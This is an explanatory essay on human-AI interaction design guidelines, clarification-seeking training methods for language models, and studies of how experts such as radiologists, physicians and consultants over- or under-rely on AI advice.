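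Participants found the guidelines on social norms (G5) and social biases (G6) the least clear. One was sure that a navigation app could not be biased. Another noticed that the same kind of app had no setting for walking speed, as if every user were healthy. A single evaluator's judgment that G6 doesn't apply is weak evidence, and Amershi and colleagues suggest using a more varied group.

The counts don't show how often products break the guidelines. Participants were looking for examples of products following and breaking them, and could earn up to $20 extra for supplying screenshots. The test of relevance was also lenient, since it mostly required that people asked to find examples could find them. Some guidelines take longer to judge than the hour or so the study was meant to last. Nobody found an example of cautious adaptation (G14) in the activity trackers, and one participant said it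 was hard to judge in a single session.

For doctors and lawyers, the bigger limitation is that the study measured whether the guidelines were relevant and clear for products like music and shopping recommenders, not whether anyone worked better with a product that followed them. Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines.

### What users prefer

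In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary users rather than designers. For each guideline, they described two fictional office products that differed only in whether they followed it. For G7, both products suggested slide layouts, but only one had a button for requesting them. Online crowd workers read both descriptions, rated the products and chose one.

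The analysis covered 1,043 people, and 87 percent preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61 percent for contextually relevant information (G4) to 98 percent for explanations (G11). These shares can't be used to rank the guidelines, because each survey described a different feature. For G4, one product explained acronyms as people used them at the reader's workplace, and the other used a standard dictionary. Some people who chose the dictionary wanted to see every possible meaning, and some didn't want software looking through their work.

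Two of the 18 surveys failed, including the one for G2. In that survey, Li and colleagues had one product offer "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 people, 22 saw no difference between the products, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet in the 2019 study, a participant had rated an almost identical hedge, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of G2. So a professional can approve a warning that most users will overlook, and a line under every draft contract saying that AI can make mistakes probably deserves little credit for meeting G2.

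The result for explanations also calls for caution. All but one of 65 people preferred the product that offered an explanation, and on average they trusted it more. But the description included no explanation, only a note that one was available. Li and colleagues warn that users may trust a system simply because it has an explanation, even an uninformative one, which could lead them to rely on it too much.

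These people were also choosing between products they had only read about. Li and colleagues left out health care because they thought experts should evaluate products where mistakes could do serious harm.

### Auditing a tool that drafts radiology reports

Suppose a hospital is trying out software that drafts chest CT reports. A radiologist looks at the images, edits the draft and signs it. The hospital asks two radiologists and an interface designer to audit the software. They use it first as newcomers and again a month later, after an update, because they could learn little about the "over time" guidelines from one session.

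They read all 18 guidelines but concentrate on those whose violation could put a false statement in a signed report or waste time on every scan. They leave the tone of the software's messages (G5) for later. For each guideline they choose, they set up a case in which a violation would be obvious and rate the result on the scale used in the 2019 study, from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". The findings here are invented but typical of what such an audit might turn up.

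| Guideline | Test | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2, how well it works | Look for error rates on chest CT | A help page gives one accuracy figure for all types of scan | Violated |
| G8, dismissal | Discard the draft | One keystroke leaves an empty report | Clearly applied |
| G9, correction | Move a nodule from the left lung to the right | The findings change, but the summary still says "left" | Clearly violated |
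| G10, doubt | Load scans blurred by the patient's breathing | The draft says "no nodules", exactly as it would for a sharp scan | Clearly violated |
| G11, reasons | Ask why the draft reports growth | A link opens last year's report, but the two measurements don't appear together | Neutral |
| G14 and G18, changes | Compare drafts from before and after the update | Sections have moved, and nobody received a notice | Clearly violated |

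To rank the repairs, the hospital needs to estimate roughly how often the radiologist misses each fault. Suppose that of every 1,000 scans, 50 are blurred, the draft is wrong on 10 of those, and the radiologist misses three of the errors. Suppose she also moves a finding to the other side in 40 reports and forgets to correct the summary in two of them. The rearranged sections don't cause errors, but they slow her by 15 seconds a report, or about four hours per 1,000.

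On these figures, the blurred scans do the most damage, with three wrong reports against two. But the contradictory summary should probably be fixed first, because it is much easier to fix. Making the software highlight every sentence that mentions the finding she has just changed might take a programmer two weeks. Training it to recognise when a scan is too blurred to read could take months and require new data.

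In the meantime, the software could leave the sentence about nodules blank whenever the image quality is poor, so that the radiologist has to write it herself. This is a simple application of G10. If it takes her a minute each time, the total is 50 minutes per 1,000 reports, which is reasonable for preventing most of those three errors. A notice before the next update takes little effort and could go out straight away. Publishing error rates for chest CT takes longer, because somebody has to test the software on the hospital's own scans, but the radiologists need those rates to know which sentences to check most carefully.

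Fixing G10 is expensive because the fault lies in the model, and a team that had planned for it earlier could have collected the right data from the start. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* describes the same problem among teams that used the guidelines, and the tools the company built in response:

- The *Workbook* helps designers, engineers and managers decide together, early in development, which guidelines to apply. Microsoft developed it with more than 40 AI practitioners.
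- The *Design Library* collects common ways of implementing the guidelines, drawn from hundreds of examples in everyday products.
- The *Playbook* lets a team explore likely failures in software that works with language, before anyone has built it.

The hospital could use the Playbook to come up with test cases and the Workbook to agree with the supplier on the order of repairs. Microsoft reports trying the tools with practitioners, but its account includes no comparison of products built with and without the toolkit.

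An audit like this one isn't enough to decide whether the hospital should buy the software. A drafting tool could satisfy all 18 guidelines and still make reports worse, for instance if radiologists read a fluent draft less carefully than they would have written their own. The hospital has to compare finished reports to find out whether the tool makes them worse.

### When guidelines conflict

Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* advises against using the guidelines as a simple checklist, partly because designers will have to trade some off against others. For example, learning from the user (G13) can conflict with adapting cautiously (G14).

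If a radiologist always deletes the sentence about harmless liver cysts, software that follows G13 will stop writing it. This saves her some work, but the next doctor to compare her reports may wonder whether the cysts have disappeared. And if the software mistakes something serious for a cyst, the draft won't mention it.

One solution is to treat style and content differently. The software can learn her preferred wording without asking, since a mistake there is easy to spot and does little harm. Before it stops mentioning a type of finding, it should tell her what is about to change (G16) and let her refuse (G17). Amershi and colleagues point out that this may be hard. If a complex model learns from everything she does, its developers may not be able to say how any one action will affect later drafts.

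Learning also undermines G2. Once the software has adapted to a year of edits, the error rates the hospital published at the start may no longer be accurate.

Confidentiality is another source of conflict. Li and colleagues found that privacy worries mainly concerned the guidelines that depend on watching the user, such as remembering recent interactions (G12). For a lawyer, confidentiality is a professional duty as well as a personal preference. A drafting tool would breach that duty if it remembered the concessions one client was willing to make and suggested them in a contract for the other side. The safest design would keep a separate memory for each client, even though the lawyer would have to repeat some instructions.

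### Guidelines for generative AI

The products in the 2019 study mostly ranked, recommended or recognised things. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and the same request can give a different result each time. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM, 2024) argues that some of the 18 guidelines don't transfer easily to generative AI. It is hard to make clear what a system can do (G1) when its developers keep discovering new abilities. Explanations (G11) may matter less to someone who just wants a good picture and can judge the result by looking at it.

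The point about explanations doesn't apply well to expert work. A lawyer needs to know whether a clause came from the firm's approved template or the AI made it up, and she can't tell from reading a well-written one. Weisz and colleagues do recommend showing the source material behind an output to help people judge when to rely on it.

Their own set has six principles with four strategies each. Three give new interpretations of familiar concerns:

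- designing responsibly
- helping users form an accurate mental model of the system
- encouraging an appropriate level of trust

The rest are specific to generative AI:

- helping users manage varied outputs
- letting user and system create something together
- preparing users for imperfect results

One strategy experts could use straight away is to highlight differences between several outputs from the same prompt. If a lawyer asks for an indemnity clause three times and the versions disagree about who pays for a data breach, she knows to check that part, though versions that agree may still share a mistake.

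Weisz and colleagues tested their principles much as Amershi's team had. Eighteen practitioners, nearly all designers, examined nine applications, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and judged whether the principles were clear and relevant. Two product teams then used the principles in their own design work. So, as with Amershi's guidelines, there is no evidence from these tests that the principles helped users do better work.

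Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, since updated) follows the stages of product development instead of the stages of use, which makes it more useful to a team that hasn't yet decided what to build. It has six chapters with worksheets, plus design patterns, case studies and workshop materials. Weisz and colleagues object that some of its advice, such as how to label data and weigh false positives against false negatives, is meant for systems that classify things.

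### Guidelines for agents

The 2019 guidelines cover what an evaluator can check in a product's interface, but an agent may carry out dozens of steps in the background. Microsoft's *UX design for agents* therefore adds that the agent's status should always be visible and that people should be able to review and control its background work, for example through a log or dashboard. Microsoft's *When AI joins the team* recommends that a person confirm any high-impact action. It also recommends naming agents by function, like "Approval Management Agent", rather than giving them human names like "Alex", which can make people expect more judgment than the agent has.

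Another Microsoft guide, for people who build agents, is organised around first use, the interaction itself and what happens when the agent is wrong. It keeps three of the four phases from 2019 but has no separate stage for the fourth, "over time".

Agents may need the most work on long-term use. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived 14 principles from 106 research papers published since 2019 and arranged them in the same four phases as the 18 guidelines. Three evaluators then scored nine agents from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged 1.14 and Claude Code 0.43, while the companion service Character.ai scored −0.36. The agents violated the principles for long-term use most consistently, averaging −1.22 on preventing unhealthy dependency and −0.50 on remembering the user's goals and values.

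The evaluators spent only about an hour and a half on each agent, so they had little chance to see it change over time. The low scores they gave mostly show that they couldn't find features such as a memory for goals, and are weaker evidence of how months of use affect people.

Zhu and colleagues disagree with Microsoft about how much initiative agents should take. Microsoft's *UX design for agents* encourages "nudging more than notifying", which can mean that an agent starts a conversation by itself. Zhu and colleagues would have agents wait for the user to start by default, because people tolerate non-urgent interruptions badly. Waiting seems safer for professionals, who already ignore most of their alerts.

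They also advise designers to put consistency ahead of accuracy, since people can learn to compensate for errors that follow a pattern. The main support comes from experiments in which people worked with an agent in real time and could presumably see its mistakes quickly. A radiologist may not find out for months, if ever, that a report was wrong, so she has little chance to learn the pattern herself. The advice works for her only if the hospital finds the pattern through testing and tells her about it.

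People lost less trust in an agent that failed to act than in one that did the wrong thing. This related finding transfers better, and it is another reason to leave the nodule sentence blank when the scan is blurred.

Many of the 106 papers studied scripted agents that were far less capable than current ones. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles describe the relationship between person and agent, whatever the technology. This is convincing for the advice that users should always be able to interrupt an agent, but less so for the advice on explaining errors, because a capable agent's mistakes can be much harder to recognise than a script's.

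Researchers have also begun to write guidelines for specific professions, as Amershi and colleagues hoped. *What Should I Do?* (2026) does this for software engineering. Participants rated guidelines for the kinds of work they had focused on in the previous three months, and could agree with a guideline only if they accepted every part of it. A hospital could ask its radiologists to rate guidelines in the same way, and their ratings would probably differ between routine follow-up scans and emergencies.

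## Building collaboration into the model's own behaviour

LookOut could display its question only at moments its programmers had chosen, but a language model has no such fixed points. When a lawyer types a request, she may get back a question, a list of options, a rough draft or a finished contract, all in the same text box. That choice comes from how the developer trained the model and any instructions her firm has added, not from a rule programmed for her particular request.

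Interface design still matters. An undo button is useful regardless of why the model acted, and the surrounding software can stop an agent from sending anything without approval. But these controls can't make a model detect that it hasn't been told which side of the contract the lawyer represents, so the developer has to train it to do that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and judgment Anthropic wants Claude to have. OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec in October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates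 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and a longer commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describe what changed.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but don't keep checking in on simple tasks | Cover every likely meaning if possible; check if the person might regret the request on reflection |
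| Staying within the task | Point out other bugs, without necessarily fixing them | Control side effects and tell the user about them |
| The user's decisions | Voice concerns, then do it the user's way | Raise what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to her |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

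OpenAI's advice to cover every meaning of an ambiguous request suits short answers. If a doctor asks for "the dose" and could mean the starting dose or the maximum, the model can give both in one line. It can't sensibly write a forty-page contract twice, so for long work it has to guess or ask, as Claude does.

Users can now override OpenAI's rule on side effects, which they couldn't before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. A hospital that doesn't want an agent to tidy up patient files along the way should remove the agent's permission to edit them, whether or not users can override the rule.

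The two companies nearly agree on how a model should treat decisions that belong to the user. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may mention that she could regret it, but shouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind.

The wording matters most on the question of dependence. Askell and colleagues consider it perfectly acceptable for someone to ask for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If the same person has said she wants to improve, Claude should help differently. So a trainee lawyer and a partner could send the same request and deserve different replies. OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's abilities is more general. Neither approach works well when an employer's interests differ from the user's. A trainee may be happy, even on reflection, never to learn to draft a lease, but in ten years her firm will need someone who can check one.

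Both companies leave many of these choices to whoever deploys the model. An "operator", Anthropic's term for a company that builds on Claude, can change or restrict Claude's default behaviour but can't turn Claude against its users' basic interests. A law firm could tell Claude to ask at most one question before drafting, or to list its assumptions at the top of the draft. Operators can also say who the users are. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should be more willing to discuss medication overdoses if the operator has explained that Claude works with intensive care teams. OpenAI similarly sets outer limits, lets developers direct their applications within them, and lets users direct the work within the limits developers set.

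The companies differ in their reasoning. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate its models' judgment and keep firm rules to a minimum. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity as their own goal, and wants them to follow a chain of command instead. The difference probably matters little when a lawyer wants a clause redrafted, though it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

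These are statements of intent, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. That gap matters here because the choice between asking and drafting is often close.

### Why models answer too soon

Developers have commonly trained models by showing people two replies to the same message and rewarding whichever they prefer. Suppose a lawyer asks for a termination clause without saying whether her client is the buyer or the seller. One reply is a polished clause and the other asks which side she represents. If the clause favours the wrong side half the time, and each wrong clause wastes ten minutes of her time, it wastes five minutes on average, while the question would have taken one. But the clause looks more helpful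 to someone who judges only these two replies, because they see the delay from the question but not the time lost later to a wrong clause.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models perform when they receive instructions gradually. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or summarising documents, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

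The models did worse mainly because they answered before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions, then built on their first attempt even after later messages contradicted it. Splitting up the wording mattered less, since the models did nearly as well as before when they got all the pieces in a single message. When the pieces came in separate messages, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. If an assistant seems to have lost track, an expert may therefore do better to start a new conversation with everything in one message than to keep correcting the old one.

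Those models are more than a year and a half old, so the 39 percent is no guide to how much the strongest current models lose. The finding still influences designers. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, cite it as a reason to build clarification into chat software, but they didn't repeat the test. A firm can run a small version of the test on twenty finished matters. For each one, it gives the assistant the full instructions in a single message, then gives them again a piece at a time. If the second set of drafts is clearly worse, the firm's model still has the problem.

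### Rewarding a reply by what happens later

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to correct the training. It scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

1. Take a conversation in which the user has a goal that the model can't see.
2. Have the model write several possible replies to the latest message.
3. Continue the conversation from each reply for a few turns, with another language model playing the user.
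4. Score each continuation, and average the scores for each reply.
5. Train the model to prefer the replies with the highest averages.

The score in step 4 has three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{task result}-\text{length penalty}+\text{interactivity}$$

The task result might be whether the code passes its tests, or how close a document comes to the one the user had in mind. The penalty lowers the model's reward as the user has to read or write more text. A language model rates interactivity, meaning how well the assistant engages the user. In the termination clause example, the model now gets credit for asking "Which side are you on?" because the question leads to a better clause two turns later.

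Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on writing, programming and mathematics. With simulated users, it performed tasks 18.5 percent better on average than the comparison models and scored 46.3 percent higher on interactivity. They then had 201 online workers write a document, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

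The time saving is the most useful result for anyone designing a tool for experts, because it suggests that the extra questions saved more time than they took. Interactivity is more doubtful as a goal, since a model rewarded for engaging people might learn to involve an expert who would rather be left alone. The workers could also make up the content of their writing as they went along, whereas a discharge letter has to match a patient's records.

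### Learning which question to ask

Training can also target the questions themselves. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started from very detailed descriptions of images. They hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary short request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The assistant's reward was the share of the hidden details it had recovered by the end. (One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debates.)

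That share can give more weight to details that matter more:

$$u_{\text{rec}}=\frac{\text{total weight of the hidden details recovered}}{\text{total weight of all the hidden details}}$$

Suppose the lawyer asks for a contract without saying which side she represents (weight 0.9), which country's law applies (0.5) or how she likes her headings (0.1). An assistant that asks about the law and the headings recovers 40 percent of the missing weight (0.6 out of 1.5), while one that asks only which side she represents recovers 60 percent.

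In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistants in 456 sessions to recreate a reference image. With the trained assistant, their images matched the reference significantly better, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is stronger evidence than a simulation.

The set-up assumes that the user already knows what she wants, since the reference image contains every answer. A lawyer often finds out what she wants by reading a draft and disliking it, so asking her questions beforehand would not have revealed that preference.

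### Remembering how someone likes to be consulted

Even a good question becomes tiresome if an assistant asks it every day. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test of whether assistants remember how people want to be helped, for example whether to confirm before acting and how much to explain.

The test has four simulated users, modelled on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and identifying details changed. Each has 14 preferences, with separate settings for work and private life. Those settings differ in 18 of the 56 cases, so an assistant that applied the same rules to a person's work and private life would often get it wrong. The users never state a preference outright, but they react when the assistant does something they dislike. Each user has 99 sessions over four simulated months, and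 five of the settings change during that time, for instance after the assistant sends a message too early.

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four language models. The three systems that store past exchanges and search them for relevant passages chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. The fourth, which kept its notes in files, did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong. For example, if a lawyer lets such an assistant file documents without asking, it might also start emailing clients without asking.

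Even when the assistant had the correct preference, its default behaviour was hard to override. This gives firms a reason to put important preferences somewhere other than the assistant's memory. The test also used separate software, which held back an action until the user approved it if the assistant had chosen that setting. A rule that no email goes to a client without approval belongs in the email system, where it applies regardless of what is in the model's memory.

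Memory also can't help with a new user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people to learn what users commonly want in matters such as timing and autonomy. The assistant then adjusted to each real user from simple feedback. In a study of 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised replies, and reported more trust and comfort as the sessions went on. The study used everyday scenarios and didn't test whether a doctor would make better decisions with an assistant that had adapted to her.

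### One request, three replies

Suppose a company's lawyer asks an AI system to draft a letter ending the contract with a courier firm. The contract allows either side to leave on three months' notice, or at once if the other has seriously broken its terms. The courier has been late several times. The AI could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | What the lawyer gets | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
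| Finished product | A complete letter giving three months' notice | The file settles every open point, or a mistake would be obvious and quick to fix |
| Draft with marked assumptions | The same letter, under a note that it gives notice and doesn't accuse the courier of a breach | She can easily change the assumption, or needs to see a draft to decide |
| One question first | "Do you want to give notice, or end the contract now because of the late deliveries?" | The answers lead to very different work, and a wrong guess would be expensive |

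Say there is a 70 percent chance that she wants to give notice, and that answering the question would take her two minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing. If she had to spend 15 minutes rewriting the letter herself after a wrong guess, guessing would take 4.5 minutes of her time on average, and the AI should ask. But a current model can redraft the letter in seconds. If a wrong guess takes her only three minutes of reading and replying, the average falls to 0.9 minutes and the marked draft is better.

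Faster models therefore give an agent less reason to ask questions when the expert will review its work before it takes effect. The reason to ask remains just as strong when the agent will send the letter itself, because redrafting can't take back a false accusation of breach. Asking is also worthwhile before the agent starts several hours of work, while the lawyer is still at her desk.

The marked draft may differ from the finished letter only by a note that takes five seconds to read, but that note makes her less likely to sign a letter based on a wrong assumption. It works only if it is short, because if the AI lists fifteen assumptions, including the date format, she will probably skip the one about the breach. The AI can sensibly ask about the point that changes the whole letter, if it is worth asking about, mark one or two others, and settle the rest without comment.

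### Experts who want the finished product

Many professionals would object to most of this. A lawyer who has written two hundred termination letters doesn't want a collaborator for the next one. In the Claude Code data, many users hand over whole tasks, and in the WORKBank data, many workers would like to. Experts are also better than novices at saying what they need, so the model may need to ask them fewer questions.

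The objection is sound for routine work, and a model trained to be sociable could serve such people badly. It is a weaker argument against questions in general. Someone who hires a builder to redo a kitchen still expects a call before the builder knocks through a wall. The expert is usually objecting to questions the assistant could have answered by itself.

Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained a model to do more of that work. In one simulated conversation, a customer wants to change the size of some boots on order but can't remember the order number or the account's email address. An agent without the training asks for these details sixteen times and never changes the order. The trained version uses the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then finds the order and the right boots.

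The training resembles CollabLLM's. The researchers stopped a run at one step, tried eight different questions, continued from each, and preferred the questions that led to more of the information the task needed. Most of the questions here were document searches, so they took none of a person's time. On the benchmark with the longest chains of searches, the trained model found 90 percent of the necessary evidence, while the same model without this training found 78 percent with an equal number of searches. In the simulated shop, the trained model completed more than twice as many tasks and asked fewer questions.

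The method has two weaknesses that would matter to an expert. The model learned what to look for more readily than when to stop, and in the document tests the extra evidence didn't yet lead to better answers. There also isn't always a best question for the model to learn. When two people compared pairs of questions, they agreed on which was better only 68 percent of the time. Even so, looking things up suits the lawyer who wants her letter finished. If the assistant can open the contract and the correspondence with the courier, it may find that her client has already decided to give notice, so it doesn't need to ask her.

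## Helping experts know when to trust the AI

When an AI assistant looks up the answers and returns a finished letter, the lawyer must still decide whether to believe it. She may accept the AI's output when it is wrong, which is called *over-reliance*, or reject it when it is right, which is called *under-reliance*. Making her more suspicious usually reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a firm has to measure both.

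### Measuring reliance

Take the law firm's 1,000 contracts again, with independent errors. The lawyer and the AI disagree about 220 of them. Suppose she looks at those again with the AI's answers in front of her and decides as follows:

| | AI right (135) | AI wrong (85) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI | 120 | 60 |
| She keeps her own answer | 15 | 25 |

$$\text{under-reliance}=\frac{15}{135}\approx 11\%\qquad\text{over-reliance}=\frac{60}{85}\approx 71\%$$

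Including the 765 contracts that both got right from the start, the pair gets 765 + 120 + 25 = 910 right. That is only 10 more than the AI alone, because she corrected 25 of its errors but also overruled it 15 times when it was right.

Now suppose the firm puts a warning on every screen that AI makes mistakes, and she becomes warier of all its answers, right or wrong. She follows the AI on 90 of the 135 and 40 of the 85. Over-reliance falls to 47 percent, but under-reliance triples to 33 percent, and the pair gets 900 right, no better than the AI alone. If the firm instead helps her tell good answers from bad ones, she might still follow the AI on 120 of the 135 but on only 30 of the 85. Over-reliance then falls to 35 percent, and the pair gets 940 right.

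Measuring these rates requires a record of what the expert thought before she saw the AI's answer. Without one, it is easy to blame the AI for mistakes she would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for doctors who couldn't. The assistant therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could also be due to chance.

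### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the case. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

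The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but the radiologists were no more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they also had useful information that the AI lacked.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

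Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors, which they describe with a formula for how a radiologist updates her opinion. It uses *log-odds*, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

$$\text{log-odds with the AI}=b\times(\text{evidence from the AI})+d\times(\text{log-odds without it})$$

An ideal reasoner has $b=d=1$ and counts as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to her own knowledge. The radiologists' $b$ was smaller than their $d$, which means they gave the AI too little weight, an error the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting in the model by Amin and colleagues.

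Giving the AI too little weight may not make up for counting the same evidence twice. In an invented example, one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist puts a particular patient's chance of having it at 20 percent, and the AI then puts it at 40 percent. If their evidence is independent, the correct combined answer is 60 percent. If they both reacted to the same faint shadow, the AI adds nothing and the answer should stay at 20 percent. In that second case, a radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half weight still ends up too high, at 38 percent.

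Automation neglect alone would do no harm. The radiologist would move in the right direction but not far enough, so any change the AI made to her decision would be for the better. The harm comes from the double counting. A campaign to make radiologists "trust the AI more" would therefore address the wrong error, and in the invented case it would push her from 38 percent towards 60.

The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and a current one would presumably be more accurate. The result about how people combine evidence is likely to remain valid longer, though it comes from radiologists using an unfamiliar tool.

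### Physicians with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports what became the best-known trial of a chatbot for doctors. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual reference sources or the usual sources only. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. For each, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group each answer came from.

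The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Chat records confirm that the physicians used GPT-4, so its advice must not have carried through to their answers. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one reason, but Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test any explanation. The comparison also slightly favored the AI, because the researchers had refined its prompt in advance while the physicians had to write their own as they went.

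That result is now out of date. In a second trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians scored higher with GPT-4 on questions about how to manage a patient. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then removed the prompting problem by having 70 physicians paste each case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and could set out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other committed to an answer before seeing it.

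In Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* followed 58 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. The researchers then randomly chose which of them could consult GPT-4o. Here are the scores from the four trials of diagnosis:

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) | 87% |
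| Pakistan, AI-trained physicians | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62% | 75% | |

The rows aren't comparable. The Spanish study, for instance, counted an answer as correct if any of three diagnoses was right, and banned reference sources in both groups. Its team includes someone from the company that makes the assistant. But within each of the later trials, physicians did clearly better with AI than without it, which Goh and colleagues had not found. None of these trials shows physicians with AI outperforming the AI alone, although the difference in Everett's trial was small enough to be due to chance.

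Physicians did outscore the AI in 31 percent of cases, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university that led the trial. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31 percent must be luck, since scores vary from one attempt to the next. Still, a physician who could recognise such cases beforehand would know when to overrule the AI.

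AI working alone has also improved since GPT-4. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's latest diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of its consultants at their level. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" means that GPT-4 could do some tasks well but failed at others that looked just as hard to a person.

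About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such work well. Consultants with AI finished 12 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25 percent faster, and received grades about 32 percent higher.

The rest had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet appeared to contain the answer, but a detail in the interview notes changed it, and GPT-4 tended to miss that detail. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and with GPT-4 plus the introduction, only 60 percent. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 16 percent of the consultants who would have solved the case by themselves got it wrong when they used GPT-4, and at least 29 percent did when they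 also had the introduction.

Wrong answers were also better written when consultants used AI. Graders who didn't know the right brand rated the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, and consultants with AI scored 18 to 25 percent higher. This held even among those who chose the wrong brand. A partner who relied on clumsy writing to spot weak analysis would have lost that clue.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted the brand case over several rounds until GPT-4 failed it. The experiment therefore measures what happens when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. A current model might well solve the case, but that doesn't help a consultant much, because she still has to find out where the new model fails.

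Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) emphasises that AI helped weaker consultants most on the shoe project, where the bottom half improved by 31 percent and the top half by 11 percent. Some of that gap would have appeared even without AI, because the researchers sorted people by one earlier task, and people who have an unlucky first attempt tend to do better on the next.

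### Showing confidence and giving explanations

Interface designers often propose that the AI should show how sure it is. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had this information, since the AI gave every answer as a probability, but they did worst when the AI was unsure. A figure of 45 percent was supposed to mean that they shouldn't rely on the AI in that case. Many of them apparently took it as a reason to worry about an X-ray they had rightly considered normal.

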